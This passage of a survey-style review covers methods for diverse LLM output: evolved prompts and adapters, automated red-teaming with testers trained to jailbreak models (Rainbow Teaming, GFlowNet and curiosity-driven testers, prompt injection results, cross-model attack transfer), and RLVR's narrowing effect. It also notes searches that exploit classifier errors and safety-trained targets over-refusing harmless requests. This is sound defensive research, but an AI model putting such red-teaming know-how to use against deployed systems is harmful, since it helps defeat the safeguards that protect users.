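Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, change what the search mutates. Their method, QD-LLM, evolves eight vectors placed before the prompt, about 32,000 numbers in all, while the model's weights stay fixed. With Llama-3-70B and 500 evaluations on a set of programming problems, it filled 41% of the grid, compared with 28% for QDAIF and 19% for ordinary sampling. The grid had 1,024 cells, so 41% is about 420 programs. Each program scored 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing,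 yet the QD-score was only 26.3. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, most of the stored programs didn't work.

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) evolves system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a user's request. (This is not the group behind DQO.) Its method, SEPO, adds prompts to a set one at a time. A language model proposes variations, and the program rejects any whose answers fall below a quality threshold. It then compares the model's token probabilities under each remaining prompt with those under the default instruction and under each prompt already chosen. The program adds the prompt that is farthest from its nearest neighbour. If one candidate is 0.5 and 0.1 away from two existing prompts and another is 0.3 away from both, it adds the second. This is close to novelty search with k = 1 and a minimum standard of quality. In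 use, software picks one of the prompts at random for each answer.

Chen and colleagues tested SEPO on four tasks with three open-weight models. A language model scored the answers on scales from 1 to 5. Average diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 and novelty from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. The gain in novelty looks larger than it is because they define novelty as distance from reference answers that the ordinary model produced, so ordinary sampling was bound to score near the bottom. SEPO had the best combined score in 8 of the 12 pairings of task and model. The fall in quality shows that fixing the weights does not guarantee keeping every gain from fine-tuning, because a system prompt can change how well a model answers.

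### Evolving a population of aligned models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, apply the same ideas to alignment itself. They evolve adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter gets three scores:

- Helpfulness is the average score from a reward model.
- Harmlessness depends on Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.
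- Honesty is accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

The search begins with 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and runs for 50 generations. In each generation, every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. One adapter dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. When choosing parents, the program favours adapters that few or no others dominate and, among equals, those with the fewest close neighbours. It then adds random noise to copies of the parents' weights, and in 30% of cases also blends a copy with an adapter from the archive. The archive is a 10-by-10-by-10 grid of the three scores, and each cell holds at most one adapter.

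EvoPref therefore mainly produces variety in trade-offs, such as more helpfulness for less caution. Guo and colleagues compared it with ORPO, a preference-training method that is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. Both methods had 48 hours of GPU time. The table gives medians over 30 runs.

| Measure | ORPO | EvoPref |
|---|---|---|
| Preference coverage | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Collapse rate (lower is better) | 20.6% | 11.0% |
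| Overlap in wording (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.297 |
| RewardBench accuracy | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| MT-Bench | 7.58 | 7.62 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5% | 53.3% |
| Safe answers to adversarial prompts | 89.7% | 91.2% |

Preference coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. It measures how widely a method satisfies preferences, not how much its answers vary. The collapse rate is the share of prompts on which responses follow nearly the same template. RewardBench measures agreement with human preferences.

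The comparison favours EvoPref because each run produces an archive of about 190 adapters, while an ORPO run produces one model. If one adapter handles cautious requests well and another handles blunt ones, the archive can cover both even if neither adapter has broad coverage. The other results are consistent with this. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that returns a single model, reached 72.5%, only slightly better than ORPO. Two other evolutionary methods that optimise several objectives at once reached 76.9% and 78.2%, and EvoPref without its archive fell to 71.2%. A fairer test would compare EvoPref with a collection of ORPO models trained on different mixtures of preferences.

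The safety result is also weaker than it looks. Llama Guard scored harmlessness during the search and also judged the final answers, so the search may have found adapters that score well because of Llama Guard's errors. On HarmBench, which the search did not use, EvoPref's safest adapter gave safe answers 91.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for ORPO, but only the EvoPref adapter was selected for safety.

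An archive that spreads models along a harmlessness scale will include some that are less harmless. Guo and colleagues classed 34% of the stored adapters as favouring helpfulness over safety, and helpfulness and safety scores had a correlation of −0.67. The method lets developers choose between different trade-offs but doesn't remove the conflict between the two goals, and someone must still decide which adapter to use for each user.

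### Can a narrow model search widely?

A search can store only what its mutation operator produces. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested language models as mutation operators, without selection. They gave a model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked it to change the program, and then repeated the request on each new version for 300 steps. They used 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs, which made 150 chains. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton in which "turn left" and "turn right" counted as the same.

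The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of chains visited fewer than 20, so over 93% of their steps returned to a structure already visited. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons from the same starting points.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited 140 skeletons on average when asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as the conventional operator, but only 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation", though that request arguably called for staying close to the original. The results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced a new one at almost every step under some requests. Gurkan and colleagues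 ran only one chain for each pairing of model and request in this comparison, and they did not test base models, so the experiment can't show that preference training caused the repetition. An archive should also reduce repetition, because it discards duplicates and starts each round from a different parent.

Using several different models may also help. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran MAP-Elites on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The grid sorted programs by how much memory they touched and by the product of their length and lifespan. With about the same number of model calls, one model alone filled 63.0% of the grid, four copies of one model filled 59.0%, and four different models filled 80.6%. The different models seem to have had different blind spots, even though *Artificial Hivemind* found that assistants give similar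 answers to open-ended requests. Total quality was highest for the mixed group according to one table in *DEI*, but highest for the copies according to a figure caption. The experiment also had few runs and covered only one game.

A base model could also serve as the mutation operator, since its answers vary more. But Wang and colleagues found that its answers are also much worse, so the judge would have to reject more of them, including unsafe ones. The search would then lose the reliability that made an outer search around an assistant attractive.

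### Descriptors, judges and cost

A grid produces variety only in the features someone chose for it. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. Adding features soon becomes impractical. If each feature is divided into three ranges, the grid has 9 cells with two features, 243 with five and 59,049 with ten.

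*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that it is easy to get a language model to propose descriptors that merely seem relevant, but hard to find ones that both push the search into new areas and produce variety useful for the task. *QD-Rec* (2026), a recommendation system, uses no grid. Instead, a language model judge compares each new entry with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel. If it isn't, the judge compares it with a neighbour, without being told which is new, and the program keeps the better one. This removes the need to choose descriptors but makes the variety depend on what the judge considers novel.

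A search can favor answers that the judge overrates. Bradley and colleagues suspected this in QDAIF because their judge's ratings mostly agreed with people's, but agreed less at the very top of the scale, from 0.995 to 1. MAP-Elites makes such errors worse by always keeping the higher-scoring answer. If ten stories with a true quality of 0.6 compete for a cell, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner will score about 0.75 on average. A better story with an accurate score of 0.7 would then fail to replace it. QD-LLM reduces random error by using the median of three evaluations and periodically rechecking some stored answers, but this doesn't help if the judge consistently overrates a certain style.

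Searching around the model takes many model calls. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. This is a minor problem when each evaluation is a quick simulation, but a serious one when it means paying for a large model. In QDAIF's poetry test, each round needed requests to write a poem, rate its quality, and identify its genre and tone. If these were four separate calls, 200 rounds took about 800 calls to fill at most 25 cells.

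Guo and colleagues estimate that 500 evaluations on the programming problems would cost $10.03 with QD-LLM at GPT-4 prices, compared with $7.80 for ordinary sampling. They assume 590 calls, which seems too low because they also say that 35% of mutations need nine additional calls each. Those additional calls alone would number almost 1,600.

This much computation is easier to justify for a design problem that people will work on for months than for a single chat request. SEPO searches only once, for a reusable set of prompts, and each answer then takes one ordinary model call.

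## Does diversity improve red-teaming?

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the faults. Much of it is now automated. One language model, the tester, writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier decides whether each answer is harmful. The tester needs to find many different faults, because any fault it misses stays in the model. Developers can also use red-teaming to test how much diversity helps in practice, by training the target on the tester's findings and checking whether it becomes harder to provoke into misbehaving.

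### Testers that repeat one success

Developers usually train a tester by reinforcement learning. The reward is the classifier's score for the target's answer, and a KL penalty keeps the prompts readable. This objective doesn't reward finding a second fault. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained a tester this way against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google assistant. The tester ended up writing almost the same prompt every time, so it had found only one fault, even though that prompt worked on Gemma-2b-it 98% of the time. The prompt worked on one of ten other models 91% of the time and never worked on the other nine.

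The narrowing can be less extreme. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tester, rewarding only successful attacks, while the target, Phi-4-mini, learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. At each checkpoint, the tester wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful goals. After 24 updates, the embedding distance between prompts for the same goal had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in all three runs. In two runs it had first risen, to 141% and 166%, so a shorter experiment could have reached the opposite conclusion. The tester's success rate against a copy of the target without this refusal training rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The distances measure only variety of approach, because Tava supplied the goals.

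*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3-8B were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained testers, but among the trained testers, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. Each request to a tester included a specific goal and a suggested method, and the attacks tended to use both, so much of the variety came from the requests.

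### Rewarding novelty

An early remedy was to reward the tester for novelty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added an entropy bonus and a reward for prompts that differed in wording and embedding from every prompt the tester had already written. This resembles novelty search, except that the tester is also rewarded for success. The tester was a GPT-2 model with only 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following targets, one of them the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2, its prompts were both more varied and more successful than an ordinary tester's. In a separate text-continuation test, neither a higher temperature nor a different KL penalty did as well.

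Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew answers from Llama-2-7b-chat that their classifier rated as toxic. This number is doubtful. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions with confused or condescending answers, yet the classifier rated those answers 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. When Lee and colleagues retested the method with Llama Guard as the classifier, it found no successful prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat or Gemma-2b-it. They also showed that a weaker classifier can mistake refusals for toxic answers. A hate-speech classifier gave scores of 0.72 to 0.96 to exchanges in which Llama 2 had plainly refused, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less.

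*DiveR-CT* (2024) identifies another weakness: rewards for differing in meaning from past prompts encourage diversity at first, but the effect fades as training continues.

### Giving the tester varied goals

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first had a language model produce thousands of specific goals, each with its own success criterion. They then trained a tester to make several attempts at each goal. Its reward was the product of scores for success, closeness to an example, difference from its own earlier attempts, and brevity. In the final version, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal before measuring difference, so the tester was rewarded for a new approach rather than a new subject.

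The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the testers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Diversity in the table is average embedding distance, and a moderation classifier judged whether attacks succeeded.

| Tester | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
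| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Same, with style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method produced nearly ten times as much variety of style as training for success alone, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. The testers also mostly ignored their assigned goals, and the moderation classifier counted any violation as a success. When only violations that matched the assigned goal counted, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the multi-attempt versions only 3%. Most of the variety in the goals therefore did not lead to variety in the faults found.

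The method worked better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the model reads. The only measure of success was whether an attack met the goal's own criterion. The trained testers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, with diversity of 0.20 to 0.21, while the untrained tester succeeded 2% of the time, with diversity of 0.23.

The later *CoFiBreak* (2026) keeps the diversity reward but restricts it to attacks above an effectiveness threshold, applying the idea of effective diversity to testing. Its tester found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternative on HarmBench. It also succeeded on 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, within ten attempts at each, against Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had not trained against. However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that adding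 a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety but made other runs collapse.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues' own method uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which trains the tester to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to a reward. With their settings, that probability is proportional to

π₀(x) · exp( E[ log c(x, y) ] / 0.1 )

where π₀ is the reference model and c is the classifier's probability that the target's answer y is harmful. If one prompt always scores 0.9 and an equally fluent one always scores 0.8, the first should be about 3.2 times as likely.

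This is also the optimum of the standard KL-penalised objective with log c as the reward and β at 0.1, so much of the method's advantage probably comes from how training reaches that optimum. The tester learns from stored prompts as well as new ones, so it can keep learning from a success it no longer produces. This eases the sampling problem that Lochab and colleagues described in RLVR.

A second stage collects the successful, fluent prompts and retrains the original tester to imitate them, giving each the same weight. This raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it from 12% to 85%. The prompts also worked on all ten other models, with success rates between 23% and 77%.

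GFlowNets are hard to train because they must estimate the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) compares prompts in pairs so that this constant cancels out. It also ignores small reward differences, which may be noise, and gives no reward to gibberish. Its tester succeeded 92% of the time and found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet.

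### Archives, specialists and species

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) introduced quality-diversity search to red-teaming. It used a MAP-Elites archive of 100 cells, each pairing one of ten categories of risk with one of ten styles of attack. The program chooses a cell to improve, favouring those with weak prompts, and has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and the cell's current one, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

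After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program also discarded rewrites that were too similar to their parents. Without this filter, success against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused strong prompts in many cells, so a full grid can contain a lot of repetition.

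The success rate also depends on what counts as harm. Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 harmful behaviours from a benchmark. Llama Guard counted 66 successes across 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's classifier counted 8 successes across 7 behaviours. In a cybersecurity test, an automatic judge passed every stored prompt, but human experts passed only 80% to 94%.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined the archive with GFlowNet training. They trained four testers, each responsible for some of 11 attack styles across 14 risk categories. A tester earned a high reward only if the answer was harmful and the attack matched both the requested category and the requested style. Every 400 steps, the program reassigned the styles according to what each tester produced most. An archive of past attacks supplied varied training examples.

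The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled, followed by the method's QD-score, which uses harm scores to measure quality.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32 | 66%, 53 | 46%, 60 |
| Trained for success only | 58%, 64 | 58%, 64 | 68%, 81 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80 | 75%, 77 | 80%, 101 |
| Four specialised testers | 96%, 102 | 98%, 94 | 98%, 130 |

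A weak attack can also fill a cell, so coverage here does not measure success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the specialised testers and the GFlowNet both had an average harm score of about 0.7 per filled cell, so the specialists' advantage there came from reaching more kinds of attack, not from stronger attacks. Rainbow Teaming's low coverage may partly reflect a difference in how prompts are labelled. Samvelyan and colleagues assume that a rewritten prompt belongs in the requested cell, while Wang and colleagues had judge models decide.

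Wang and colleagues trained the specialists using the same judges that later scored them, which could inflate the results. Their method still led when they relabelled the attack styles with a different model, but they did not recheck the harm scores, which came from Llama Guard 3 in both training and testing.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Shelar and Desell replaced the fixed grid with species, groups of similar prompts that form during the search and guide the choice of parents. They compared two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups. They ran each combination ten times against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 evaluations per run. A moderation model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with illicit activity.

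The median score of the best 50 prompts was 0.60 without species and between 0.63 and 0.80 with them. The two grouping methods did not differ reliably. The best prompts became less diverse over time in every version, even with species. Two versions reached 0.80. The first typically ended with just two species, one of which held nearly all the grouped prompts. Its grouping method links prompts through chains of neighbours, so two prompts with little in common can share a species if both resemble a third. The second typically had 55 species, with high-scoring prompts spread over many more topics. Without the grid, what counts as different therefore depends on the similarity measure and the grouping rule.

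### Training the target on the findings

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether training on their attacks could make a model safer. They collected 1,500 prompts from 15 runs against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,200 of them and held back the other 300.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the held-back prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
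| Success of PAIR, another attack method | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The fall to 0.3% overstates the model's robustness because the held-back prompts came from the same kind of search, with the same categories and styles. A new search, which could adapt to the retrained model, still succeeded 39% of the time. That is a large improvement from 92%, with little measured loss of helpfulness, but developers should repeat the search after training instead of only retesting old prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to help more, but they ran only one.

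This result can't show how much diversity contributed, because there was no comparison with a narrower training set. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison by fine-tuning six copies of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different red-teaming method, and testing every copy against every method. The copy trained on prompts from their two-stage tester was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning testers, and its scores on six general benchmarks barely changed. None of the other five copies withstood the two-stage tester.

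The six training sets differed in more than diversity. The success-only tester supplied essentially one prompt, and the curiosity tester supplied none that worked. Two other sets were varied but consisted mostly of failed attacks, and the copies trained on them were also vulnerable. The experiment therefore supports training on attacks that are both varied and successful. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would need sets with equal numbers of successful attacks that differ only in how similar those attacks are. Kwon and colleagues ran a similar cross-test that included Rainbow Teaming and report that their more varied attacks also produced a stronger defence. In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Shelar and Desell did not use the attacks they found for safety training.

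A target that learns only to refuse may also start refusing harmless requests, which general benchmarks can miss. Tava guarded against this by including harmless requests in the DPO data, with the original answer preferred to a refusal. After 12 rounds, refusals of harmless requests had risen by 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points in the three runs. The tester's median success rate in training still rose from about 4% in its first three updates to 40% in its last three, even though the target was learning from the tester's successful attacks. Tava argues that repetitive attacks give a target less to learn from. That is plausible, but all three runs rewarded the tester only for success, so they can't show that a more varied tester would have left the target safer.

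### Which models can serve as testers?

A preference-tuned assistant used as a tester may refuse the task or repeat itself. Beutel and colleagues found that a tester with safeguards might refuse, so they started from a model that followed instructions but had no safety training. Hong's, Lee's and Wang's groups each used GPT-2, an old base model. When Lee and colleagues tried a larger tester, Llama-3.2-1B, both success and diversity improved significantly.

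More recent experiments show that a released assistant can also write red-teaming prompts. Tava used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and told it that the work was an authorised safety evaluation. At every checkpoint after training began, at most 2.9% of its prompts were invalid, a category that includes refusals. Shelar and Desell used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the prompt writer and the target. An unrestricted model is therefore helpful but not always necessary, at least with open-weight assistants of this size.

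Repetition may be the more lasting problem. Kwon and colleagues argue that archive methods often miss highly harmful cases because they depend on how well a fixed model follows instructions. Gurkan and colleagues found that assistants often return to the same few programs when asked for repeated changes. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) trains the tester further, using DPO to teach it which prompts succeed and removing duplicates from the preference data to improve diversity. Preference training can therefore produce a better tester if the preferences reward finding faults. These studies did not compare a base model with its own assistant version in the same search, so it remains unclear how much preference tuning itself limits a tester.

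Repairing a model requires more access than testing it. Most of these methods involve only sending prompts to the target and reading its answers, so outside researchers can train an open-weight model as the tester and use it on a commercial model if the provider allows it. The number of queries may be an obstacle, since each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training attacks. Only someone who can change the target's weights can train it on the findings.

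Open models also help attackers. Lee and colleagues trained a tester against Llama-2-7b-chat, and 65% of its prompts also worked on GPT-4o. Keeping unrestricted testers private would therefore offer limited protection, because attackers can build their own tester from open models and train it against an open target.

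## Does narrowing limit what reinforcement learning can discover?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model samples during training, so a red-teaming tester that settles on one attack stops finding others. The same limit applies when a model learns mathematics or programming through RLVR, where a program checks each answer. If narrowing makes a correct approach too rare to sample, further training can't bring it back.

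Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. GRPO, the usual method, samples a group of perhaps eight answers to the problem, and about 92% of the time they will all fail. When they do, no answer beats the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

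### A worked example of pass@k

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a broad model might solve each problem with probability 0.3 per attempt, while a narrow one solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
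| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The broad model's score at k attempts is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, while the narrow model's can never exceed 0.50. The narrow model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the broad model scores higher with two or more attempts. The broad model is also the better starting point for further training, because a group of eight of its answers to any problem has a 94% chance of containing a success, whereas the narrow model gets no successes to learn from on half of the problems.

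### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models narrower. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They tested both versions on six benchmarks, using the same prompts without worked examples.

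The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The same reversal appeared in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

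With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing doesn't explain the base model's success on these problems, although the check covered few of them.

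Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view, reporting that RLVR changes the model's final outputs more than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In Yue and colleagues' tests, learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

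Yue and colleagues' conclusion applies to the training recipes they tested. They suggest that larger-scale training or interaction over many turns might produce new abilities. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

### The overtraining reply

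A fall in pass@256 is a net figure, so it could hide new abilities behind larger losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this is what happens. (They are not the group behind DQO or SEPO.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

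1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁵

More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. By this standard, only problems that the model fails in all eight attempts have room for improvement.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs. The share of problems the model solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the training effort eventually went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

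One study looked for new abilities by tracking 265 test problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, it solved only 38 and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains. If a model's true success rate on a problem is unchanged, a single success is as likely to appear in the first 256 attempts as in the second 256, so chance should make some problems seem gained and about as many seem lost. Among changes backed by at least five correct answers, which are unlikely to be noise, there were 3 gains and 32 losses at the end of training.

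Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on both of the harder benchmarks they used, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. With GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such failures, but their method gives each failed answer a reward of −1. This moves probability away from the model's repeated mistakes and could make a rare correct solution more likely.

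This shows that RLVR doesn't always reduce pass@256, but it doesn't settle whether the model learned anything new. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 23%. Raising the success rate to one in 100 increases that to 92%. Chen and colleagues would count this as an expansion of what the model can solve, while Yue and colleagues could say that the model could already produce the solution. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a solution must be before finding it counts as a discovery.

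### Training less on solved problems

The practical remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much further training could raise pass@k. If p is the success rate, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The method averages this over the values of p that are plausible after eight attempts. With k set to 16, problems with no successes get 67% of the total weight, those with one get 23%, and those with four or more get none.

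The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages. The results in both trained columns without gating come from a method that weights successes less than failures. Gating builds on that method.

| Benchmark | Starting model | No gating, 20 passes | No gating, 5 passes | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
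| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 and prevented the fall in pass@256. On the first three benchmarks, it preserved the starting model's range without noticeably extending it. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain means three more problems solved. Stopping training after five passes recovered much of the loss without a new method. Each figure comes from a single training run.

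*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one model family on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of its method's advantage came from keeping problems that the base model could already solve.

Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains by adding outside solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit before running GRPO. Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method but fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from stronger models. The teacher supplied the missing approaches, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone.

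### Replaying varied solutions

Lochab and colleagues' simulation showed how sampling can make one of several equally rewarded answers crowd out the rest. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) saw the same imbalance develop between two groups of correct answers. Smaller samples generally made it worse.

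They then ran 900 simulations with various starting proportions. In 832 of them, one group became so rare that it was expected to appear less than once per batch. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 steps.

Their remedy, TAR, stores solutions before training begins. For each problem, it samples 128 answers from the starting model, discards the wrong ones and keeps up to three that are far apart in embedding space. During GRPO, it retrains the model on a stored solution only if that solution has become less likely. If b is the average fall in log-probability per token, the weight on the solution is

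max( 1 − exp(−b), 0 )

A solution whose tokens are typically half as likely as before gets a weight of 0.5, and one that has become more likely gets no weight. TAR also concentrates the correction on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks for two small Qwen2.5 models. It includes DQO, which rewards the volume that a group of answers spans, and a method that gives unlikely correct answers more reward than likely ones.

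| Training | 0.5B: pass@1 / pass@8 | 0.5B: embedding distance | 1.5B: pass@1 / pass@8 | 1.5B: embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 20.9 / 44.2 | 0.080 | 36.7 / 59.9 | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 24.8 / 45.4 | 0.057 | 37.9 / 60.2 | 0.055 |
| TAR | 24.9 / 46.9 | 0.073 | 41.2 / 61.1 | 0.064 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7 / 45.3 | 0.070 | 37.6 / 59.3 | 0.069 |
| Extra reward for unlikely answers | 16.4 / 40.9 | 0.133 | 23.8 / 56.5 | 0.098 |
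| DQO | 14.7 / 29.8 | 0.457 | 33.0 / 56.4 | 0.206 |

TAR recovered some of the variety that GRPO lost and had the best average accuracy at both sizes. With TAR, only 0% to 4% of the starting model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely. But its pass@8 score was at most 1.5 points higher than GRPO's. Constantly replaying the stored solutions kept the model too close to its starting point.

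The two methods that rewarded unusual answers increased embedding distance but left the models less accurate than before training. This doesn't rule out rewards for rare outcomes, because very small models may be easier to push into unusual nonsense, and Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling worked well on puzzles.

### Why raw entropy is a poor guide

Developers often monitor entropy during training, and some add a bonus for keeping it high. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show that total entropy mixes three quantities:

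H = H(right or wrong) + p · H(right answers) + (1 − p) · H(wrong answers)

Here p is the probability of a right answer. The table applies the formula to three versions of the running example, using natural logarithms. In each version, the eight wrong answers are equally likely.

| Model | Total entropy | Entropy over correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, with A, B, C and D in the ratio 4:3:2:1 | 2.37 | 0.99 |
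| Always right, with the same ratio | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Right half the time, but only with A | 1.73 | 0.35 |

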